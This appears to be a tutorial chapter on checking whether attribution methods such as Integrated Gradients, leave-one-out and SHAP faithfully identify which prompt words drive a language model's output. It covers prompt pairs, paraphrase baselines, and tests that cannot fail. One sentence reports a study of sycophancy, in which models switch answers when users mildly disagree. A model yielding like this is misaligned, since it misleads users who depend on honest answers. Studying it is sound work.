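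BLiMP pairs differ in the word to be predicted, not in the prompt, but they are a good source of ideas for prompt pairs. From "Katherine can't help herself", we can make the prompts "Katherine can't help" and "Robert can't help", and measure logit(herself) − logit(himself). Based on grammar, this difference should be higher for the Katherine prompt, and we can run the model on both prompts to check.

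Guesses about which words matter can be badly wrong even with much stronger models. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 on questions from CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no problems about cause and effect. They ran each question 100 times, then another 100 times with each single token removed. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when they removed the token "hard" from "hard-working". A second question was nearly identical apart from the names of its variables, yet accuracy on it started at 8%, and removing any one of many different tokens raised it to almost 100%.

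In the same study, deleting each question's description of the background conditions, the causal structure, or both lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though a formal solution needs this information. Someone who chose words by their role in the argument would have expected these deletions to lower accuracy substantially and the deletion of "hard" to have no effect.

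The "hard" result is striking, but it comes from deleting "hard" and leaving the fragment "-working", in a question that Clarke and colleagues chose as an illustration. They also didn't measure how often a harmless rewording of the same question changes the answer. On the question that started at 8%, many removals had a large effect, so it would be a mistake to single out one token as the cause. A large effect from an edit is evidence about a particular word only if other edits of the same size have smaller effects.

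### Comparing a swap with a rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for medical questions in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, after removing questions where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They then counted how often a model changed its answer when they swapped all the gender words, such as "he" and "she", and when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The first figure alone would look like serious gender bias, but the difference between the two was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27).

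A 70-billion-parameter version did respond more to the gender swap than to the paraphrase, with answers changing in 7.4% of cases versus 6.0% (p = 0.038). Most of that 7.4% still can't count as evidence of a gender effect, because the paraphrase alone changed nearly as many answers.

Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. A tester wants to change a variable, such as the patient's gender, but can only change text, so every edit combines the intended change with a particular choice of words. Replacing "male" with "female" also changes how common the words are and how well they fit the surrounding text, and stating the same fact differently might have a different effect. In the trophy pair, the model might respond differently to a change from "big" to "small" than to one from "large" to "tiny", even though the change of meaning is the same. Writing the pair more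 carefully doesn't remove the problem, because the meaning has to be expressed in some wording.

They solve this by measuring how much the model responds to wording alone. For each prompt, another language model writes a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, within half a percentage point where possible. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that the paraphrases changed from 5% to 60%, the rate at which answers to one medical question flipped rose from 6% to 14%. Without matching, the comparison would therefore understate the importance of small targeted edits and overstate that of large ones.

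They then test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. For each prompt pᵢ, with targeted edit pᵢ′ and paraphrase pᵢ″, they compute

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. One choice for d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for answers with no overlap. A paired t-test then shows whether the average Δᵢ is reliably above zero. Flip rates give one number for the whole dataset, so for these they use a bootstrap: they redraw the prompts at random 1,000 times, with repeats, and see how often the targeted edit still has the higher rate. When they expect a particular direction, they use a regression,

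yᵢ′ − yᵢ″ = β dᵢ + error

where yᵢ′ and yᵢ″ are the outputs after the edit and the paraphrase, and dᵢ is now +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the edit. The slope β is the average shift.

Yang and colleagues applied the first two tests to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. The dataset has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes/no questions about treatment. Yang and colleagues ran 120 significance tests, one for each combination of two models, four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures. Only five results were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", and all were in the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Neither swapping nor removing gender words had a detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

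The choice of comparison made a large difference. Yang and colleagues also tried putting the same irrelevant sentence before each description, "A family member came with me to the appointment." The table gives the smaller model's extra answer flips, in percentage points, on the question of whether the patient could manage at home.

| Edit | Beyond a matched paraphrase | Beyond a fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
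| Swap gender words | 0 | 2 |
| Remove gender words | −2 | −1 |
| Add hedging words | 0 | 12 |
| Add expressive words | 17 | 26 |

Hedging looks influential beside the fixed sentence, but it also changes far more tokens. Against a paraphrase of similar size, the extra flips disappear.

Repeating the original prompt isn't a sufficient comparison either, because it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of answer. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than this randomness, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing the prompt.

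A method this strict might be unable to detect any effect. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than they did for paraphrases. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not change the answer, had almost no effect.

They also found a real gender effect in Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse and measured the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". In 4,472 biographies, changing the gendered words to female ones lowered this difference by about 0.5, which cuts the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%. The chance of seeing such a consistent shift without a real effect was negligible. Yet for the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more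 answers than paraphrasing did. The logit differences typically had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

A good reason to measure logit differences instead of counting flips is that a flip depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found the same problem when users mildly disagreed with a model's answer. The effect on flips was about 40 percentage points larger for questions where the model was already close to switching answers than for questions where it was certain.

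The null results in MedPerturb are weaker evidence than the positive result in Bias-in-Bios. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed modest effects. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would inflate the baseline and hide real effects of the targeted edit. Screening the paraphrases can reduce this risk. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two other models to judge each paraphrase and dropped any that either rejected, leaving 262 of 285.

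Not every model reacts this much to wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the value-related phrases in clinical cases given to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' decisions rarely changed, even when the paraphrases aimed to replace every word of a phrase, but they changed much more often when the edit reversed the values at stake. A tester therefore can't assume that the rewording effect will be the same size in another model or task.

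### When a pair can count against a method

A prompt pair can't show that an attribution method missed a cause if the model responds to the swap no more than it responds to harmless rewording. Suppose replacing "big" with "small" in the trophy prompt moves D by 0.9, but harmless rewordings often move it by 1. The swap then doesn't show that the model uses the adjective's meaning, so a method that scores "big" near zero might be right, even though the correct answer depends on that word.

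For the trophy pair, suitable rewordings include "large" for "big", "won't" for "doesn't", and "since" for "because". Each changes one word, as the swap does, but keeps the expected answer the same. The tester should also reword the "small" prompt, in case the model is less stable on that one. Suppose 19 such rewordings move D by at most 1.2, while the swap moves it by 5. If the swap were just another rewording, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 changes.

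Most short sentences cannot be reworded well in 19 ways, so it is often more practical to write many pairs, reword each prompt once or twice, and run a paired test on the whole set. This test supports a conclusion only about the set, because some pairs may have no effect even when the average effect is clear. A method's low score on one of those pairs does not prove that the method missed anything.

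The tester should decide which pairs to keep before looking at any attribution scores. Otherwise it is too easy to find reasons to drop the pairs on which a favoured method did badly. Pairs that fail the check may still help to detect false alarms, where a method gives a high score to a word with no effect. Excluding them from the search for missed causes leaves only pairs with large effects, so a method that does well there may still overlook words with a small but real influence, like the gender words in Bias-in-Bios.

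## Scoring the attribution, and tests that no method could fail

Suppose that swapping "big" for "small" in the trophy prompt lowers D from 3 to −2, a far larger change than any harmless rewording causes. The tester then runs an attribution method on the prompts to score each token's contribution to D. The tester can compare these scores with the measured effect of 5 in several ways, some much stricter than others. Some attribution methods pass the comparison no matter what the model does.

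### Rank, sign and size

The loosest rule is that the changed word should have the highest score. When several words count as evidence, researchers use variants of this rule. *NormXLogit* (2024), for instance, uses the dot product, which sums the scores of the evidence words, and average precision, which rises as those words move up the ranking. It applies both to BLiMP and notes that they measure plausibility there. With a prompt pair, the model's own output shows that a word matters.

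Even so, a faithful method may not rank "big" first. The measured effect shows that "big" matters, but not that it matters more than every other word. The word "trophy" may well do more to raise the logit of "trophy". A fairer test requires "big" to score higher than words whose replacement changes D less. Those replacements have to change the word's meaning. Swapping "because" for "since" may barely change D, but D could still depend on having one of them in the prompt.

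Sign and size need more care, because most methods compare a word with a reference such as a blank, while the swap compares "big" with "small". Suppose D is 1 when the adjective is blank. A method that accurately compares each adjective with the blank gives "big" a score of 2 and "small" a score of −3. Neither number is close to 5, but the difference between them is exactly 5. For a method that uses the same reference on both prompts, the prediction to check is therefore

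predicted effect = (score of "big" in its prompt) − (score of "small" in its prompt)

The sign is right if the predicted and measured effects point the same way, which would happen half the time by chance. Even so, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the gradient-based methods they tried predicted the sign of an effect poorly in Inception V3, a large image classifier.

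The size is right if the two numbers agree within the tolerance. For a whole set of changes, Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − measured change)²

An infidelity of zero is perfect, and the value depends on which changes the tester includes. A common alternative is the correlation between predicted and measured effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses this measure for edits to a model's internal values. It scores each edit with Integrated Gradients, removes one edit at a time, measures the change in the output, and computes the correlation for each response. Correlation is more lenient than infidelity, because a method whose predictions are all a tenth of the measured effects still gets a perfect correlation.

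The attribution should also change little when nothing relevant has changed. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) tests this with sentences built from templates. Each contains one noun that agrees with the word to be predicted and one that doesn't. Replacing these nouns with others that agree in the same way should leave the model's decision process unchanged. The test assumes that the model treats the old and new nouns alike. An unchanged output is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

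### When the test repeats the attribution

Leave-one-out usually removes or blanks a word, but it can also substitute another word. If the substitute for "big" is "small", its score is

a = D("big" prompt) − D("small" prompt)

This is the definition of the measured effect, so the tester has computed the same number twice. The two results will match for any model, including one with random weights.

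Leave-one-out with a blank has the same problem, although it is harder to see. Once the adjective is blank, the two prompts are identical, so they have the same D, which we can call D₀. The predicted effect is then

(D("big" prompt) − D₀) − (D("small" prompt) − D₀) = D("big" prompt) − D("small" prompt)

D₀ cancels, so the prediction again equals the measured effect exactly. D₀ would cancel even if the blank had made the model's output absurd.

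Some methods are leave-one-out in another form. Integrated Gradients moves every word from the reference to its real value at once, which produces intermediate sentences that may mean nothing. To avoid this, *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real value and keeps the others fixed. But the slopes along each word's path add up to the difference in output between the path's two ends, so before any rescaling, the word's score is the output for the full prompt minus the output with that word masked.

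Ordinary Integrated Gradients becomes unfailable when the partner prompt serves as the reference input. This is a tempting choice, since it is natural text and matches the comparison that the test makes. Let x be the "big" prompt and b the "small" prompt, and let k be the position where they differ. The score of token j is

aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · (average slope for token j on the path from b to x)

1. For every unchanged word, xⱼ = bⱼ, so (xⱼ − bⱼ) = 0 and aⱼ = 0.
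2. By completeness, all the scores add up to D(x) − D(b).
3. Only aₖ is left, so aₖ = D(x) − D(b), which is the measured effect.

The changed word ranks first, with the right sign and size. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that completeness forces this result whenever the input and reference differ in a single variable. The same would happen if the tester had swapped "the" for "a". SHAP behaves the same way if it fills in absent words from the partner prompt, since restoring an unchanged word then leaves the prompt as it was.

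Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the same algebra as a strength in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They explain a classifier's diagnosis from a medical image by using a generated healthy version of that image as the reference. They prove that if the healthy version differs only in the diseased region, Integrated Gradients gives every other pixel zero, and they call this a perfect attribution. It may be useful to a doctor, because it shows how the classifier's score divides among many changed pixels. But every other pixel gets zero because the method subtracts its value in one image from the same value in the other. For a prompt pair, a program that compares the two texts and highlights the word that differs would produce the same ranking without running the model.

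The table shows which rules a method can fail when the swap has a real effect. Ranking here ignores signs.

| Attribution | Changed word first | Right sign | Right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with the partner word | can fail | cannot fail | cannot fail |
| Leave-one-out with a blank, difference between prompts | can fail | cannot fail | cannot fail |
| Integrated Gradients from the partner prompt | cannot fail | cannot fail | cannot fail |
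| Slope at the real prompt × (x − b) | fails only if the score is zero | can fail | can fail |
| Integrated Gradients from another fixed reference, difference between prompts | can fail | can fail | can fail |

A test can also favour a method without guaranteeing that it passes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for deletion tests on linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the test replaces inputs with zero, removing input i changes the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × input computes exactly this product and gets the best possible score, as do Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out. If the test adds random noise to the inputs instead, the average change depends only on wᵢ, and methods that report the slope alone are optimal. The model is the same in both tests, so the replacement determines which method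 wins. The paper also compares more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the ranking again depended heavily on the replacement.

### How to make failure possible

Using a third adjective doesn't fix the partner-prompt problem. If the reference is the "small" prompt and the tester swaps "big" for "heavy", the new prompt still differs from the reference only at the adjective, so each score is again a plain difference in D, and so is the prediction.

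The reference has to differ from the prompt in at least two words, so that the method has to divide the change in output between them. The usual references for Integrated Gradients, such as a prompt made of mask tokens or zero embeddings, meet this condition. The tester should choose a reference before looking at the pair and use it for both prompts.

A method that satisfies completeness still can't fail a comparison between the difference in its total scores and the measured effect. If r is the shared reference, the scores on the "big" prompt add up to D(x) − D(r) and those on the "small" prompt to D(b) − D(r), so the totals differ by exactly the measured effect. Sarpong and Commey say of completeness checks in general that methods with the property pass trivially. The useful test is whether the change in scores appears on the word that changed.

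Integrated Gradients can fail that test badly. One example is D = min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the support that two words give to an answer, and the model needs both. Swapping the second word changes (x₁, x₂) from (1, 3) to (1, 0) and lowers D from 1 to 0, so the measured effect is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives the second word a score of zero before and after the swap, so it predicts no effect. The score of the unchanged first word falls from 1 to 0 instead, which keeps the sum of the scores equal to D. The Shapley value predicts only half of the effect.

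### Saturation

Gradient × input fails for a simpler reason. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), suppose the changed word has the value 0 in one prompt and 2 in the other. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but gradient × input predicts an effect of 0 at both points, because the input is zero at x = 0 and the slope is zero at x = 2.

With a second variable, gradient × input also gets the ranking wrong. Let f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 0.1y, and take the point (2, 1). Gradient × input scores x at 0 and y at 0.1, so it ranks y first, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting y to zero lowers it by only 0.1. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives the correct scores, 1 and 0.1. In the version with one variable, Integrated Gradients from 0 also gives the correct score of 1, but it could not have given any other score, because only x differed from the reference.

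Gradient × input can greatly underestimate an effect even where the function isn't completely flat. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The slope at 1 is about 0.034, so gradient × input gives only 3% of the effect, but a tester who checked only signs would miss the error because the sign is right.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to gradients in language models. Their method adds the function's curvature, meaning how fast its slope changes, and the shift in the model's predictions when a token is masked. Curvature helps when the slope is zero at a single point, but the example function is flat all around x = 2, so its curvature there is zero too. The masking term, a form of leave-one-out, could still detect the effect. HETA's scores are never negative, so they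 can't show whether a word supports or opposes the answer.

Using the logit difference as the output removes one source of saturation. When a model gives "trophy" a probability of 0.999, that probability can hardly rise, so its slope with respect to each word is tiny, however much the word matters. Logits have no such ceiling, but units inside the network can still saturate whichever output is used.

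### Scoring the same quantity

A tester could also fail a good method by measuring the wrong output. Suppose the swap from "big" to "small" lowers the logit of "trophy" by 1 and raises the logit of "suitcase" by 4. An attribution of the "trophy" logit that predicts an effect of 1 is accurate, but it looks badly wrong if the tester compares it with the measured effect on D, which is 5.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) sets out what an attribution must specify before it can be tested: the quantity it explains, what stays fixed, the target output, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. A faithfulness test should then change only the tokens that can receive a score, keep the rest fixed, and measure the same quantity. If the attribution explains an answer the model has already written, the test should measure the probability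 of that answer instead of letting the model write a new one.

Nguyen, of Guide Labs, tested how much these choices matter on 120 factual questions, using the small open model OLMoE-1B-7B. Integrated Gradients ranked the prompt tokens differently depending on whether it was applied to the answer token's logit, log-probability or probability, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between the three rankings. Using a logit difference avoids part of this problem. The term that converts logits to log-probabilities is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and D is the same whether it is computed from logits or log-probabilities.

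The set of eligible tokens matters just as much for the ranking rule. When every token could receive a score, the words the model had already generated received 29% of the total, the question 25%, and formatting tokens 36%. Anyone looking for the changed word at the top of this ranking would often find a formatting token. Excluding the generated words also changed the order of the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63. Nguyen excluded these words by setting their reference values equal to their real values, which forces their scores to zero. The same subtraction makes the partner-prompt test impossible to fail, but here it is a legitimate way to leave words out of the attribution.

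OLMoE also shows that completeness can fail. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the real prompt, the router sometimes switches experts, and the output jumps. Integrated Gradients misses this change because it uses only slopes. For example, if a function is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, its slope is zero on both sides, so Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 0 even though the function rises by 1.

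In OLMoE, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output was large, and it did not shrink steadily with more steps along the path. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50, and 47% with 200. Keeping the router's choices fixed cut it to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a simple linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the gap. On a model like OLMoE, Integrated Gradients from the partner prompt could fail the size rule after all, though it would still give every unchanged word zero.

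The rankings nevertheless contained useful information. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, separately restored them in the same order, and compared the results with random orders. The attribution did better than random on 91% of target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. How far the scores were from adding up was only weakly correlated with how well the ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

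Nguyen concludes that rejecting these attributions for failing completeness would discard rankings that the deletion and insertion tests show to be correct. "Correct" is too strong, since beating five random orders is weak evidence. But attributions can fail completeness and still do well on the deletion and insertion tests, because a method can put words in a useful order while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. A tester could use these scores to find the most important words, but not to predict how far D will move.

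### Leave-one-out as the standard

If leave-one-out can't fail a one-word test, it may seem a natural standard for judging other methods. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to judge two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which differ in how they handle attention. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

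The main argument for leave-one-out is that it depends only on what the model computes, not on how the computation is arranged. You et al. illustrate this with f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the equal-split rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the rule gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero. You et al. then built two small networks that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, although identical functions should give 1.

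They also used existing BERT sentiment classifiers for the main comparison, without further fine-tuning. They masked one token at a time and correlated the resulting changes with each method's scores. As a second measure, they removed tokens from least to most relevant, then from most to least relevant, and took the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

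| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Deletion gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short reviews in SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. take this as evidence that passing relevance back through the attention weights introduces errors. But AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap on these reviews, so which method scores better depends on the measure.

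The table also contains the best argument against using leave-one-out as the standard. Leave-one-out has a smaller deletion gap than both of the methods it is used to evaluate, and on IMDB its gap is less than half of theirs. Part of the reason may be that the IMDB test removed tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out measures them singly. You et al. also acknowledge that masking a token may give the model input of a kind it rarely saw in training. A low correlation with leave-one-out might then reflect the model's reaction to masks. Swapping one natural word for another largely avoids the masking problem and keeps leave-one-out's main advantage, which is that the measured effect depends only on the model's outputs.

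The difference between single tokens and blocks is harder to avoid. In the product example, removing one input lowers the output by 24, and removing all three also lowers it by 24. Leave-one-out scores each input 24, which matches the effect of removing it alone, but the scores sum to 72. Integrated Gradients from zero scores each input 8, so the scores sum to the correct total but don't match the effect of removing any one input. No three scores can match both the individual effects and the total. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, including these two, match removals of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

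Their experiments show the same trade-off. When they deleted pixels from a picture of a handwritten zero, the pixels ranked highest by leave-one-out had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 deletions, those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients did. A one-word swap checks what an attribution implies about one word while the others stay in place. Integrated Gradients can fail that check and still better predict the effect of changing many words together.

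## What each result shows, and what it leaves open

Each prompt pair shows whether changing the word changed the output and whether the attribution method flagged that word, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Method flagged the changed word | Method did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Output moved | Hit, unless the sign or size is wrong | Miss |
| Output did not move | False alarm | Correct silence |

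"Moved" means that the model's output changed by more than it does under harmless rewordings. The tester needs to define "flagged" in advance, for example as a predicted effect of at least 1 in either direction. Suppose the measured effect of swapping "big" for "small" is 5 and the tolerance is 1. A predicted effect of 4.5 is a hit, 0.2 is a miss, 2 has the wrong size, and −4.5 has the wrong sign. The wrong sign is worse than the miss because a user who believes it may delete a word that was keeping the model from making a mistake.

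Correct silence alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that scores every word zero always achieves it. False alarms are hard to establish. If the tester replaces "big" with "huge", D may stay the same because both words favour "trophy". A method that gives each word a score of 2 relative to a blank is then right, because the equal scores predict no change from the swap, but a tester who looked only at the "big" prompt would see a false alarm. The output can also stay the same because effects cancel inside the model.

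False alarms are easier to identify in a model that has to ignore certain words. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained such models on beer reviews in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article in one half of the review to "a" or "the" according to the label. In the other half, they chose between "a" and "the" at random. Only the articles that depended on the label could help to predict it, and the models were over 97% accurate. When these informative articles were in the second half of the review, they received 12.0% of the attention weight on average over 11 training runs, while the useless articles received 12.6%. Part of this may have a harmless explanation, because the network mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention step. Even so, a user who read the weights as an attribution would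 conclude that the useless articles mattered just as much as the informative ones.

### Wrong signs

The fullest study of wrong signs comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each input, they take the token with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and compute

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the token)

where f is the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the token's score is positive, confidence should fall, so ΔC should be positive. If the score is negative, ΔC should be negative. The test records a violation when the two signs differ. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

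Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on eight model architectures and nine datasets. The six tasks ranged from sentiment and news topics to questions about images. Six of the architectures add attention to older kinds of network. The other two, VisualBERT and LXMERT, are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested these two only on questions about images. The table gives the average share of violations.

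| Method | Older networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × size of the value vectors | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention combined across layers (rollout) | not tested | 43.4% |
| LRP on the last attention layer | not tested | 46.1% |
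| LRP × attention gradient | not tested | 26.5% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not tested | 21.2% |

Every method had violations. On the transformers, gradient × input did slightly worse than random scores, and Integrated Gradients did only five points better. Even the best method gave its top token the wrong sign about one time in five.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against the prediction. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model classifies a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative, and attention gives both phrases positive scores. This misleads readers if they take a high weight to mean that a word supports the prediction, but not if they take it to mean only that the model used the word.

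Liu and colleagues conclude that a method needs to be able to give both positive and negative scores, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had 31% violations, and multiplying it by the gradient cut this to 2%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and using only its size gave 15%, even though size alone leaves every score positive. On news topics, size alone did better than sign alone, with 7% against 18%. A method that can only give positive scores is still right when the word it picks out strongly supports the prediction.

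The violation rates also depend on the test, which counts any change in the wrong direction, however small, and removes tokens instead of replacing them with natural words. The rates for transformers come from two models that answer questions about images, so they are a poor guide to error rates in current language models.

Later work found wrong signs without removing anything. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of an image network by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours, so they knew which pixels supported each answer and which opposed it. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It even gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours.

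Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar split inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a few active features out of many. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. They changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". With a nonlinear classifier, the sizes of the SHAP scores and the sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.28. The correlation between the signed scores and signed effects was −0.16, which was not distinguishable from zero.

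Xie and Al-Moubayed sensibly conclude that importance and direction need separate tests, but their experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. The SHAP scores explain the classifier, but the experiment compares them with effects measured in GPT-2, so SHAP could be right about the classifier and still appear wrong. The scores are also averages over 2,000 sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared both kinds of score using only active features, scores for individual sentences had a small positive correlation with the signed effects (0.14 for a linear classifier), while the averages had a negative one (−0.31).

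Another test used 100 pairs, each made by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the test could detect most of the edits. The SHAP scores were then rated on how well they picked out the changed features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. Scoring both prompts of a pair avoids having to rely on the one that lacks the word.

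Signs can be accurate in a narrower test. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), signed scores closely tracked the measured effects of patching internal values, with rank correlations of 0.99 on mathematics and 0.93 on health. The patches used the same reference, response and positions as the scores. The paper warns that predicting the effects of such patches is not the same as predicting the full effect of changing the prompt.

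### Two words that are each enough

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive if it contains "gorgeous" or "seductive". Let a be 1 if "gorgeous" is present and 0 if it isn't, and define b in the same way for "seductive". The output is

f = max(a, b)

With both words present, a = b = 1 and f = 1. Replacing "gorgeous" with a neutral word leaves f at max(0, 1) = 1, so the measured effect is 0. The same is true of "seductive", so leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0.

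The Shapley value of each of the two words is ½. Whichever word is added to the review first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution is ½.

In the outcome table, leave-one-out's result on this pair is a correct silence, and the Shapley value's is a false alarm because it predicts an effect of ½. However, replacing both words lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out's zeros do not show that neither word matters.

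Which method is wrong depends on what "importance" means. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output however the other features change. Here neither word is necessary, but each is sufficient. Leave-one-out measures a kind of necessity. According to *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), the Shapley value measures how much a feature adds on average to the sufficiency of a random set of other features.

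If the claim was that changing "gorgeous" alone would change the output, ½ is wrong and 0 is right. If the claim was about the word's average contribution over all orders, ½ is right. If the claim was that "gorgeous" would be enough by itself, both scores are too low, because the word alone takes the output from 0 to 1.

The Shapley value also gives ½ and ½ when the model needs both words, so that f = min(a, b). A user who sees only these scores can't tell the two models apart. Running four versions of the review does distinguish them:

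| Words present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "gorgeous" | 1 | 0 |
| Only "seductive" | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A single swap compares only two versions of the prompt. If it has no effect and another word in the prompt could support the same answer, the tester should replace that word too before concluding that the first one didn't matter. Zhou and colleagues note that deletion tests also have trouble with such cases, because whichever word the tester removes first looks useless.

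### What a failure refutes

When a method fails on a pair, the fault may lie with the method, its settings, the chosen output, the pair itself, or some combination of these. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, the images had a very dark grey background, with each colour value at 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Integrated Gradients fell below their pass mark when the reference input was pure black, but passed when it was the true background colour. Someone who had tried only black, a common default, might have blamed the method for a poor choice of reference.

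The choice of which tokens can receive a score can also cause a miss. In an example from Nguyen, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". For the word "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of the score to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. A tester who changed "black" to "white" would probably record a miss. But when only the prompt's words can receive scores, "black" gets the highest score.

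Several checks help to narrow the blame:

- Repeat the attribution with other reference inputs, chosen in advance. If the method fails with all of them, the reference is a less likely cause.
- Increase the number of steps or samples. If the scores keep changing, the fault may lie in the approximation.
- Run the code on a linear model. There, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the slope times the distance from the reference must agree exactly if they use the same reference. Xie and Al-Moubayed used this to check their code.
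- Rewrite the sentence with different nouns, and move the changed word to another position. A failure that disappears may come from a quirk of the original wording.
- Try the method on a model that is certain to use a particular word.

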